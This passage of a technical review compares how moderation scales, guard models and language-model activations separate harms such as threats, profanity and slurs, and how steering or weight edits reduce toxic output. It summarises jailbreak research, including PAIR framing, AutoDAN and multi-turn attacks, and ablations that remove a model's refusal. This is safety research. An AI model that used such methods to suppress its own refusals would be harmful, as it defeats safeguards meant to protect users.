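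The scale had a reliability of 0.94 out of a possible 1, and every pair of items was positively correlated, from 0.31 up to 0.93 for violence and genocide. Low agreement between raters isn't necessarily noise, because a strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers. Using a single scale also doesn't require giving up the separate ratings. When a language model predicted the items and its outputs were combined, the result had a correlation of 0.843 with the hate score, compared with 0.839 for a model that predicted the score directly.

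But severity is different from kind. In a Rasch model, a comment's item ratings affect its score only through their total, so two comments with the same total from the same raters get the same score, whichever items produced it. The model also predicts higher ratings on easy items than on hard ones. A politely worded call for violence breaks this pattern because it rates high on violence and low on insult. The items fitted the model well, so such comments may have been uncommon in the data.

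The scale also had no item for profanity, and raters answered most of the questions only when a comment mentioned an identity group. It would therefore mostly not measure a threat to a former partner or swearing about a printer. Kennedy and colleagues' evidence supports one scale within hate speech, which is a narrower claim than one scale for threats, slurs, profanity and harassment.

Even within hate speech, slurs appear in more than one category. Kennedy and colleagues list them with profanity and insults under "hostility", the second of five levels of hate, but their examples of dehumanisation, violence and genocide also contain slurs. They also underlined known slurs for the raters, many of whom might not have recognised the rarer ones.

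Cruder scales can rank harms in odd ways. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) turns the Jigsaw labels into one score by adding hand-chosen weights: 12 for severe toxic, 9 for identity hate, 8 for threat, 6 for insult, 5 for obscene and 4 for toxic. A comment labelled toxic, obscene and insult scores 15 and one labelled toxic and threat scores 12, so any cut-off that catches the threat also catches the insult.

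The severity of a toxic comment is still related to the kind of harm people see in it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants saw a threat in 30% of slightly toxic comments and 59% of extremely toxic ones. They saw identity attacks in 57% and 85%, respectively. These results fit a design in which all categories share a severity component and each also has its own component, but they don't show whether models are built that way.

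### What moderation systems separate

Perspective API's separate scores let a developer set different thresholds for threats and profanity. The API has no score for slurs, which would fall mainly under identity attack or profanity. The documentation of the *perspective package*, a tool for using the service from the R programming language, describes the specific scores as experimental, with less training data and testing than the main toxicity scores. A developer who wants only one score can partly avoid flagging friendly swearing by using "severe toxicity", which is less sensitive to it.

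Perspective has also influenced language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 29 papers that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another service when Perspective closes.

Newer guard models, which are language models trained to check prompts and responses, usually give a verdict on the whole text and then name a category. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compares several on Arabic text. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and a category. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, adds a middle verdict, "controversial", which a developer can treat as safe or unsafe. For one Arabic model, treating it as unsafe raised the share of responses counted as unsafe from 2.9% to 5.6%. Developers get only this one setting, whereas Perspective gives them separate scores for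 different categories. FanarGuard gives just a safety score from one to five.

Llama Guard 4 takes its categories from a list by the industry group ML Commons. The list includes violent crimes, hate speech, privacy and defamation, but has no category for profanity or harassment. When Abdelnasser and colleagues sorted several older datasets into the same scheme, they put profanity into "Others (harm)", together with harassment and bullying, misinformation, evading the police and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. They put insults into hate speech, even though its definition refers to protected attributes. One of the datasets scored each prompt for several harms, and the researchers kept only the highest score, which discards the overlap between, say, an insult and a threat of violence.

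A single verdict covering all categories can also catch far more of the unsafe responses in some categories than in others. Among Arabic responses that human annotators judged unsafe, Llama Guard 4 caught 29 of 69 about intellectual property but only 2 of 42 about hate. Qwen3Guard caught at least 80% in every category, so a single verdict need not be this uneven.

Perspective suits the fiction service better than the ML Commons list because it scores profanity and threats separately. With the ML Commons list, the operator would have to look for threats under violent crimes or hate speech and would have no category for swearing.

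## Measurements of how models represent different harms

Shah and colleagues made the broadest measurement of harm categories inside a model, using 55 probes, and their result supports a single direction. Each probe separates harmful questions about one topic, such as weapons, data theft or racial hate, from everyday instructions. Other researchers have measured much less overlap between their directions. The results differ partly because the researchers built their directions in different ways, and partly because some probes respond to wording more than to harm.

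### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

Shah and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Their harmful examples were ten questions per subcategory from one dataset, and their harmless examples were ten instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They trained probes at every layer on the attention output for every token of each prompt. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data from the same sources, with little difference between subcategories.

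They then measured how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy. Singular value decomposition finds the dimension that captures as much of a set of vectors as possible, then the best dimension perpendicular to it, and so on. A dimension's share of the "energy" is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along it. If σ_i is the singular value of dimension i, then

share_i = σ_i² / Σ_k σ_k²

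The leading dimension held at least 95% of the energy in every layer except the second-to-last.

That requires a great deal of overlap. Suppose *n* directions have equal length and every pair has the same positive cosine *c*. The leading dimension is then their average, and each direction's cosine with the average is √((1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*), as in the earlier section on merging. Squaring this gives the leading dimension's share:

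share₁ = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

For one dimension to hold 95% of the energy of 55 directions, every pair of directions needs a cosine of about 0.95. This is an estimate, because longer vectors count for more in the real calculation. Joad and colleagues' directions for eleven kinds of refusal have pairwise cosines of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, one dimension would hold only about 55% of their energy. The four *DAPI* probes in the worked example also have about 55% of their energy in one dimension.

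Even at 95%, each direction keeps a remainder with about 22% of its length, which could in principle distinguish the categories, but there is little sign that it does. Shah and colleagues clustered the probe directions and compared the clusters with the dataset's own broader groups of harms. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The average over layers was 0.0003, and no layer scored above 0.072. The words that score highest on the probes also show little distinction between categories. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their top ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

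Besides the dominant direction, the activations contain at least one more direction, perpendicular to it, that separates the two sets of prompts almost as well. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still about 87% accurate. They also resembled each other, with a leading dimension that held at least 84% of their energy in every layer.

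But the new probes may be detecting something other than harm, since a probe can use any difference that separates its two sets of prompts. The top words for the new racial-hate probe at layer 28 included "thriller", "film" and "hardware". The original probes also did much worse on unfamiliar data. On 100 school maths problems and 100 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, their combined accuracy averaged 65% across layers, where guessing would give 50%.

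Shah and colleagues also intervened on the model by removing either all 55 directions or only the leading one at five layers. They then ran 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and had Llama Guard 3 judge the replies. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to check for damage to the model. They repeated the test on Qwen2 7B.

| Directions removed | Llama: safe replies | Llama: MMLU | Qwen2: safe replies | Qwen2: MMLU |
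|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
| Leading direction only | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

An increase from 89% to 91% is two prompts out of 100, which could easily be chance. Ablation did very little, regardless of which directions it removed.

Steering away from the leading direction did much more. At the best setting, all of Llama's replies were safe, with a small loss on MMLU. Against AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites a harmful prompt over many rounds, steering cut the success rate from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2, the attack succeeded every time, with or without steering. The result also depended on where in the model the directions came from. Steering Llama with directions from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, gave no consistent improvement.

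These experiments support using a pooled direction to reduce harmful replies in general, at least in Llama. They don't test whether an operator could suppress one harm without affecting another, because Shah and colleagues never steered along a single subcategory's direction. MMLU also doesn't measure over-refusal, since a model could answer exam questions well and still refuse to write a villain's dialogue.

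### Why the measured overlap varies so much

A shared baseline makes category directions look alike, as with Gangloff's mathematical concepts. If the average activations for threats, profanity and harmless text are all equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle. The threat and profanity directions both start at the harmless point, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. The same holds for any number of equally spaced categories in a space with enough dimensions.

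A cosine of 0.5 between two differences in means is weak evidence of a shared harm component if both use the same harmless examples, because we would see the same value if harmless text were just one more category, with all the category averages equally far apart. A cosine of 0.95 is stronger evidence, since it means the two harmful averages are only about a third as far from each other as they are from the harmless average.

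The forum post *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs* compares three categories of harm (safety, law-breaking and policy), using ten malicious and ten benign prompts written for each. It reports three different directions, but later drops law-breaking because that category overlapped heavily with the other two.

Shah and colleagues' tiny samples probably do not explain their high figure by themselves. Chance differences in the ten harmless prompts affect every direction in the same way and increase the overlap, while chance differences in each category's ten questions affect only that category and reduce it. If all the averages were pure noise of the same size, the two effects would balance at a cosine of 0.5, by the triangle argument. This suggests that something systematic separates the 550 harmful questions from the ten Alpaca instructions, although the reasoning applies to differences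 in means and trained probes may behave somewhat differently. The systematic difference might be harm, or it might be the style of a dataset made up of similar questions.

The choice of token positions also matters. Training on every token means that the word "the" counts as a harmful example whenever it appears in a harmful question, which may be why it was among the top words for weapons. Many such tokens have nothing to do with the category, which could make the 55 probes more similar. Researchers who study refusal usually read the activations after the user's instruction has ended. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, uses the last five tokens of the prompt template because activations there contain less about the topic of the request and more about how the model is about to begin its reply.

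By that logic, refusal directions should differ less between harm topics than harmfulness directions do, and Zhao and colleagues report that they do. But Joad and colleagues' refusal directions overlap much less than Shah and colleagues' harmfulness probes, probably because the categories are of different types. Questions about weapons and tax fraud differ in topic, but a model may treat both simply as harmful requests, whereas different kinds of refusal have different grounds. Cosines from one comparison are therefore a poor guide to the other, and neither comparison includes profanity as a category of abusive output.

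### Evidence for several distinct signals

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions without choosing categories first. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and recorded its activations before and after. They then fitted a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b* to describe the change:

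*h*_after ≈ *W* *h*_before + *b*

Singular value decomposition of *W* − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, gives the main directions along which safety training moved the activations.

The largest direction predicted refusal in the later layers. At layer 14, it responded mostly to the harmful subject of an example prompt asking how online communities promote divisive ideologies. Smaller directions at the same layer responded to how the request was framed. One was sensitive to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and tended to reduce refusal. Another responded when "Imagine" appeared with an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help", a combination typical of an automated attack called PAIR. When Pan and colleagues removed that direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other attacks. Removing the largest direction at layer 25 eliminated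 refusal.

This is good evidence that safety behaviour uses more than one direction, but the smaller directions track how a request is framed, not which category of harm it involves. For the fiction service, the direction for fictional framing might matter as much as any direction for threats, since almost every request to the service would activate it.

The number of directions also depended on the layer and the training method. With ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, one direction was enough to describe the change in the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 and fell to one at the final layer. With preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies, the number kept rising through the final layer.

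Pan and colleagues also compared a standard refusal probe with the 100 largest directions. The probe's cosine with each direction was close to zero, although the best direction at each layer predicted refusal about as well as the probe did. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe combines many separate signals. This is geometrically possible because an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.1 with each one. A pooled direction can therefore detect well without aligning closely with any of the signals it combines.

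Zhao and colleagues distinguish harmfulness from refusal partly by using cases where a model mistakenly accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The activations for wrongly accepted requests lay closer to those for other harmful requests at the last token of the instruction, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

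Zhao and colleagues made use of that gap by building a detector from the harmfulness signal, which they tested on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. On Qwen2 it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also kept working after they fine-tuned the model to accept harmful requests. As a hypothesis for future work, they suggest that this could help explain why training a model to misbehave in one area sometimes makes it misbehave in others. The training may act on a refusal signal that all harms share and leave the more category-specific harmfulness signals in place. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, but *HARC* reports that attacks suppress both before the model starts to write.

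*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the steps reasoning models take towards a harmful answer. Its dataset contains 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces, labelled with 16 types of behaviour, such as overriding a refusal, breaking a harmful task into steps or suggesting ways to avoid detection. People labelled 691 of the sentences, with good agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them. Some of the resulting behaviour vectors were almost perpendicular. For instance, supplying harmful knowledge and concealing harm had separate directions throughout the layers of QwQ 32B.

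Near-perpendicular vectors are weak evidence that a model represents harms separately, since random directions would also be nearly perpendicular. Detection is a better test. The methods that use activations had F1 scores between 0.70 and a little above 0.85 when they only had to tell harmful sentences from safe ones, and between 0.25 and 0.50 with all 16 labels. A drop is inevitable with more labels, and linear probes had the right label among their top five guesses about 97% of the time. So the activations contain information about the specific behaviour, but one direction per behaviour isn't enough to identify it reliably. The method that produced the near-perpendicular vectors in QwQ 32B scored 0.33, below the 0.42 of a plain difference in means.

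Multi-turn conversations are a useful check on what differences between directions mean. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used three automated attacks against three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Crescendo starts with innocent-looking messages and escalates. ActorAttack approaches the goal indirectly through a network of fictional characters, and X-Teaming plans a strategy before carrying it out. All three pursued the same 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless counterpart on the same topic so that subtracting one from the other would remove much of the topic.

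The attacks had identical goals but produced different harmfulness directions. Crescendo's and ActorAttack's directions were the most similar, while X-Teaming's was nearly perpendicular to both. These differences must come from how the conversations went, since the kind of harm was the same. Differences in wording could also explain a low cosine similarity between a threat direction and a harassment direction, if people usually phrase the two differently.

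A direction from one attack worked moderately well on the others, though best on its own. Husieva and Alvarez measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Scores rose as the conversations went on and generally fell when the researchers left out the earlier messages, so a monitor that reads only the latest message would miss part of the signal. The fiction service's problem also appears in their test set, where one of the 50 "harmful" goals asks for a monologue in which a character threatens to hurt someone, which a crime novelist might reasonably want.

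### Harm, vocabulary and register

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may have learned particular words, sentence patterns or a general style. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested this by replacing the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the structure. A probe trained with harmless prompts from the Dolly dataset scored 100% on the original prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. On the innocent versions it scored 27.5%, so it still classified most of them as malicious. On JailbreakBench, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 18%. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words.

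Shah and colleagues' probes made similar mistakes. They gave high scores to "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives and to "threat" in a forecast of thunderstorms.

Olmo 3 7B allows a stronger test because copies of the model from throughout its training are available. The direction for each of seven harm categories is the difference between the mean activations on 1,000 harmful prompts and on 1,000 Alpaca instructions. The copy from the very start of training has random weights, so it cannot have learned anything about harm, but its directions already separate harmful from harmless test prompts almost perfectly. This is possible because different words produce different activations even in an untrained network. At the same stage, a direction for the truth of statements about cities separates true from false statements much less well, so the problem probably lies in the harm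 datasets.

Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowers the early AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but it stays near the maximum for violence and privacy, so other cues must remain. When the cleaned prompts from *False Sense of Security* are the harmless examples, the untrained copy scores close to chance and the score rises over training, as expected if the model is gradually learning something about harm. Rephrasing those harmless prompts changes their sentence structure and brings back the suspiciously high early scores, so sentence structure alone can be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

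In Olmo, the directions for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime, and other non-violent crime lie close together. Privacy is the furthest from the rest, with hate speech and discrimination in between. Part of this arrangement is visible before any training, so that part must reflect the wording of the prompts. The arrangement changes most during the first 100,000 training steps and then settles. When the model learns to follow instructions, privacy and hate speech move somewhat closer to a general harm direction, but the seven directions never merge. Some closeness to the general direction is guaranteed because it is derived from the same seven categories.

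High scores late in training are more convincing because they persist when the vocabulary changes. A developer who compares a threat direction with a profanity direction should still run the same comparison on an untrained copy of the model, if one exists, because any overlap or separation there comes from the texts.

A harm direction measured at a single token may reflect which token it is rather than whether the prompt is harmful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, following Zhao and colleagues. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the prompts' scores, possibly because harmful and harmless prompts end in different words or punctuation. Among prompts with the same last token, models trained in the same way still largely agreed on which scored higher, with an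 average correlation of 0.74 in a subset of the runs. The direction therefore contained some reproducible information beyond the token's identity, but that information may not be about harm.

The method used to find a direction affects which surface features it includes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied how Qwen3 1.7B declines questions it can't answer, which is a different behaviour from refusing harmful requests. The difference-in-means direction picked up the topics of the questions and whether they concerned recent events, while the probe's direction mostly captured register and the opening words of a refusal. The ten tokens that scored highest on the probe's direction were all versions of "as".

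Sensitivity to words isn't always a fault in the probe, however, because the model's own behaviour sometimes depends on them. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) added 24 harmful words to each of 96 prompts and compared each result with the same prompt plus a neutral counterpart of the word. Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the topic of the prompt. Steering the model along the direction of the average difference changed refusal.

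They then used the direction to score 71,583 words in Qwen3.5 4B. Sexual terms and slurs scored highest, above "bomb", "gun" and "hack". Words such as "poetic" and "whimsical" had negative scores. If other models behave similarly, a single slur in a novelist's request could do more to trigger a refusal than a mention of a bomb. A direction for slurs would then overlap with refusal because the model reacts to the word, whether or not the request is hateful.

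### Distinct directions with similar effects

Two directions can be perpendicular and still do the same thing to a model's output. Let *R* be the strength of the model's tendency to refuse. For a small push of size α along *w*, the change in *R* is approximately

Δ*R* ≈ α (∇*R* · *w*)

where ∇*R* is the gradient, the direction in which refusal rises fastest. In a space with two dimensions, suppose ∇*R* is (1, 1). A push along (1, 0) and an equal push along (0, 1) both raise refusal by α, although their cosine is zero. The cosine describes how the directions relate to each other, while the effect depends on how each relates to the gradient.

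Zhao and colleagues' two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet steering along either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. Someone who measured only refusals, without also asking the model whether a request could cause harm, would conclude that the two directions were interchangeable. Pan and colleagues' PAIR direction had a more specific effect, but they could establish this only by removing the direction and testing several kinds of attack.

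Conversely, steering along two similar directions can have noticeably different results. Two directions with a cosine of 0.95 differ by a vector about a third as long as either of them, and the model's output may be very sensitive to that difference. Shah and colleagues' energy figures can't rule this out.

Good detection doesn't guarantee useful steering either. In Olmo, directions from the untrained copy separate the test prompts almost perfectly, but steering the finished model with them tends to produce incoherent text, and rescaling them doesn't give reliable control over refusal. Directions from later in training work better. Steering towards harm with them can make the model refuse nearly everything, but steering away from harm lowers the refusal rate only modestly from its starting value of about 31%.

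## Experiments on removing abusive language from model output

*DAPI* provides the clearest comparison of one direction with several for abusive wording. On GPT-2 Large, switching among category vectors lowered toxicity more than using a single toxicity vector, especially for threats and identity hate. But the experiment changed several things at once, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain came from separating the categories.

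### Five vectors and a rule for choosing among them

*DAPI* trains its five probes together to tell the categories apart, using GPT-2 Large's final-layer activations averaged over all tokens in a comment. It does not change the model's weights. The fifth probe, "other", covers toxic comments with none of the four specific labels.

The probe vectors came out rather similar at first. The words nearest to the insult, obscenity and "other" vectors were largely the same swear words. To push the vectors apart, the training adds a penalty on their cosines:

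*L* = *L*_C + λ Σ_{i<j} |cos(*w*_i, *w*_j)|

Here *L*_C is the ordinary classification loss and λ, set to 0.01, is the weight of the penalty. The penalty reduced the average cosine from about 0.36 to 0.25, while accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The threat vector also became easier to interpret. Before the penalty, its nearest words included "murdering" and a stray piece of computer code, "ThumbnailImage". Afterwards they were "kill", "stabbing", "murdering", "deaths" and "fatalities".

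As the model generates text, the method compares each vector with the average activation of the text so far and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity. If that similarity is negative, the method makes no change for the next token. Otherwise, it subtracts α times the chosen vector from the activation that determines the next token. It sets α each time by making a trial change to the activation and measuring how much the next-token probabilities shift. α averaged 16.8, close to the 17 used in a fixed-strength version.

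The subtraction happens at the very end of the model, which makes its effect easy to work out. The model scores each candidate word by multiplying the final activation *h* with that word's output vector *e*. After steering, the score is

*e* · (*h* − α*w*) = *e* · *h* − α(*e* · *w*)

For a given α, each category vector therefore changes a word's score by the same amount in every sentence. If *e* · *w* were 0.1 for some swear word, an α of 17 would lower its score by 1.7 and divide its odds relative to an unaffected word by about 5.5. In effect, the method has five lists of word penalties and uses the context to choose one. No later layer can mix the categories again, as happened with steering in the middle of a model.

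The method's drawback is that it works through vocabulary. For the fiction service, the words nearest to the threat vector would come up in almost any murder scene, but the threat "I know where your children go to school" contains none of them. The identity-hate vector has a similar problem. Its nearest words are "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which are names for groups rather than slurs. Whenever the method selects this vector, it probably makes the model less likely to mention gay people, whether the sentence is friendly or hostile. *DAPI* does not measure this side effect.

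### Toxicity by category

The main test used 1,199 sentence openings from the web, taken from a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that is especially likely to draw toxic continuations. The model continued each one for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scored the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers also grouped the prompts by the specific Perspective category in which each scored highest. For this comparison, they used a fixed steering strength rather than the adjustable one.

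| Prompt category | No steering | One vector | Several vectors | Further cut from several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 | 10% |
| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 | 56% |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 | 53% |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 | 47% |

*DAPI* attributes these gains to imbalance in the training data. Under this explanation, a single vector mostly captures the common categories (insults and obscenity) and does poorly on the rare ones. The single-vector results partly fit this, with toxicity falling by 48% for obscene prompts and 47% for insults, but by only 41% for threats and 32% for identity hate.

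But imbalance does not explain the insult result. Insults are one of the two largest categories, and in the pooling calculation their direction was close to the count-weighted one. A single vector should therefore have handled them about as well as a vector of their own, yet using several vectors nearly halved the remaining toxicity. Choosing a vector to suit the context may have helped even for a common category. The single vector may also have been too weak, since the comparison includes only one setting for it.

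*DAPI* does not include a baseline with a single vector trained on balanced data, which would help to distinguish between these explanations. If such a vector closed most of the gap, developers could keep the simpler design.

The category names in the table don't fully match the prompts tested. The evaluation put prompts that scored highest for profanity in the insult group. Its "obscene" group contained prompts that scored highest for flirtation or sexually explicit content, even though "obscene" is the training label closest to profanity. The obscene row therefore mostly shows how a vector for swearing performs on sexual prompts, which may be why it improved least. There are no separate results for profanity, slurs or harassment.

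The scores also measure overall toxicity, whatever the prompt's category. If a steered model removed the swear words from a threat but kept the threat, its score would probably still improve. This may be why the single vector did better on threats than its low cosine with them would suggest. Perspective's separate threat score would have been a more direct measure. An operator who wants to block threats and allow swearing can't tell from the table whether the steered model does either.

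The overall advantage of several vectors also depended on the test. With adjustable strength, they lowered the average score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.415 to 0.089 (79%), while one vector lowered it to 0.224 (46%). The pattern was similar on GPT-2 XL, which is about twice as large. On 2,500 examples from another dataset, FairPrism, several vectors lowered the score by 37% and one vector by 20%. Four language-technology specialists also compared continuations of 100 prompts, and they more often judged the method's output less toxic than each alternative's. All these results come from short continuations by small, old models that were not trained to follow instructions or refuse, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a current chat model.

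### What the component tests add

The "other" vector turned out to be essential. *DAPI* gives results for the full method and for versions with parts taken away, apparently one after another:

| Version | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.089 |
| Without adjustable strength | 0.140 |
| Also without the penalty on similar vectors | 0.140 |
| Also without the "other" vector | 0.274 |
| One vector | 0.224 |

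The method did worse than a single vector when it used only the four named categories. *DAPI* suggests that the human-defined categories miss some kinds of toxicity and that finer ones might help. But the "other" vector is a catch-all rather than a finer category. Its nearest words are mostly swear words and general terms such as "disgusting" and "filthy", and it seems to work as a fallback for text that does not resemble any of the named categories. This supports combining a general direction with specific ones more than using specific directions alone.

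If the removals are cumulative, making the vectors less similar had almost no effect on toxicity. The penalty on similarity could still make it easier to suppress one category without affecting another, but overall toxicity scores would not show this.

Subtracting a mixture of all five vectors, weighted by their similarity to the text, worked almost as well as subtracting only the nearest one. Toxicity was 0.106 with the mixture, compared with 0.089 with the nearest vector alone.

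The rule for when not to steer mattered more, particularly for fluency. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a sample of ordinary text badly:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*_i | *x*_<i))

The sum runs over the *t* tokens of the sample, and *p*(*x*_i | *x*_<i) is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 18.77 without steering, 20.11 with one vector and 18.78 with the full method. The single vector was always on, whereas the full method did not steer at negative cosines, so this difference is not clear evidence in favor of category vectors. When the researchers made the full method steer at negative cosines too, its perplexity rose to 21.90, worse than the single vector's.

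So the fluency advantage came from leaving harmless text unsteered, which a developer could also do with one vector. Wikipedia articles seldom trigger steering, so the perplexity test is weak evidence of how fluent the model is when steering is active. Better evidence comes from the specialists, who rated the steered continuations about as natural as the unsteered ones.

### Removing one shared subspace

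Several research groups have taken the opposite approach and removed a set of directions for toxicity as a whole. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) introduced ProFS in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*. ProFS uses pairs of toxic and harmless texts to edit the model's weights once, so nothing extra has to run while the model generates text.

At each layer to be edited, ProFS subtracts the activation for the harmless text of each pair from the activation for the toxic one. It then removes the part of these differences that lies along the average harmless activation, which mostly reflects common words such as "the" and "and". Singular value decomposition finds the main directions *v*₁ to *v*_k of what is left. The final step removes those directions from the output weights *W* of the feed-forward block, a part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time:

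*P* = *v*₁*v*₁ᵀ + … + *v*_k*v*_kᵀ

*W*′ = (*I* − *P*)*W*

After the edit, the feed-forward blocks in those layers can no longer produce output along the *k* directions. Two directions per layer were enough for GPT-2 Medium, while the larger models needed ten. The edit, computed from 500 pairs of texts, lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 48% to 27%, while preference training on 2,000 pairs lowered it to 36%. The effect varied by model, with toxicity falling from 42% to 30% in Mistral 7B but only from 46% to 43% in OPT 6.7B.

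Without first removing the part for common words, the edited GPT-2 Medium had a toxicity of 10%, but its perplexity tripled and its output was largely nonsense. A low toxicity score is therefore not much use without some measure of fluency.

The subspace's dimensions do not necessarily correspond to separate harm categories. In one layer of GPT-2 Medium, the words nearest to the main direction were strong swear words and crude insults, and those nearest to the second included "damn", "stupid", "really" and "kinda". These two directions seem to differ more in strength and register than in kind of harm. In another layer, the words nearest to a third direction included sexual terms and words for sexual violence. A developer could remove only some of the directions, but that would not obviously separate threats from swearing.

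ProFS is unusually robust to swapped labels. Swapping the toxic and harmless labels of a pair changes the difference *t* to −*t*. The decomposition depends only on the sum of *tt*ᵀ over all the pairs, and (−*t*)(−*t*)ᵀ equals *tt*ᵀ, so the main directions stay the same. With half the pairs swapped, toxicity was 28% after the ProFS edit, whereas preference training on the same data raised it to 51%. This robustness does not extend to cases where raters confuse two harms, such as threats and insults, because that changes more than the sign of *t*.

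*Projecting Out the Malice* argues that editing each layer separately, as ProFS does, picks up noise from layers that hardly represent toxicity. The paper's method, GloSS, collects candidate directions from every layer, keeps the most toxic ones and combines them into a single subspace for the whole model, with enough dimensions to account for 75% or 80% of the variation among the selected directions. GloSS reduced toxicity by between 38% and 54% in six models and did at least slightly better than ProFS in each. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect on toxicity.

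Removing individual vectors is not enough to prevent toxic output. The same researchers ranked the feed-forward output vectors of two small models by similarity to a toxicity probe and switched off the 500 most similar. Toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3 0.6B, because the models could still produce toxic words by combining other vectors.

GloSS decides which directions are toxic by checking how many of each direction's nearest words appear on a list of bad words. It gives a direction a score of

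overlap(*v*) = (number of listed words among the nearest *m*) / *m*

and keeps the directions that score well above average. A direction for threats in clean language would probably score near zero, and GloSS would discard it. The researchers say that a toxicity classifier could replace the word list. As tested, though, the "global" toxic subspace is probably closer to a subspace for profanity and other offensive vocabulary.

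*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two other methods that act at or near the final layer. It first identifies toxic words in a model's own output by deleting each word and checking whether the toxicity score drops. It then computes which changes to the final activation would most affect the probability of those words, and removes part of the activation along the main directions of those changes. This lowered Mistral 7B's toxicity from 50% to 31% but hardly changed GPT-2 Medium's.

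In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues edit the final matrix, which turns a model's activations into word scores. Their method, EigenShift, decomposes this matrix into separate directions, finds those that are more active before toxic words than before harmless ones, and shrinks their influence. One of their examples shows that this can affect a subject as well as abusive language. The original model continued a prompt with a news-style sentence about an alleged rape, and the edited model wrote "assault" instead. The researchers count this as a success, but the original sentence reported a crime without abusing anyone, and a crime novelist might want to keep that wording.

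These are some of the overall results, all on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Method | Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS | GPT-2 Medium | 48.0% → 26.8% | 29.7 → 32.5 |
| ProFS | Mistral 7B | 42.5% → 30.4% | 7.5 → 8.0 |
| GloSS | Qwen3 8B | 45.2% → 25.3% | 10.6 → 11.4 |
| GloSS | Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% → 22.8% | 15.8 → 17.4 |
| Gradient subspace (Singh) | Mistral 7B | 50.4% → 31.4% | 7.7 → 9.2 |
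| EigenShift | Mistral 7B | 9.9% → 4.7% | 6.3 → 9.9 |

Toxicity scores are not comparable between papers. Unmodified Mistral 7B scores 42%, 50% or 10%, depending on who measured it and how. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues found that ProFS and EigenShift reduced Mistral's toxicity by about the same amount, but EigenShift raised perplexity more. Adding their own method to ProFS lowered toxicity from 35% to 30%, so the ProFS subspace had not captured everything that contributes to toxicity.

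Singh and colleagues also tested a version that removes the subspace only when a classifier predicts toxicity. On Mistral 7B, this version reduced toxicity to 29%, compared with 31% when the subspace was always removed, and perplexity rose to 8.6 instead of 9.2. This is further evidence that some of the benefit in *DAPI* comes from steering selectively and does not require separate categories.

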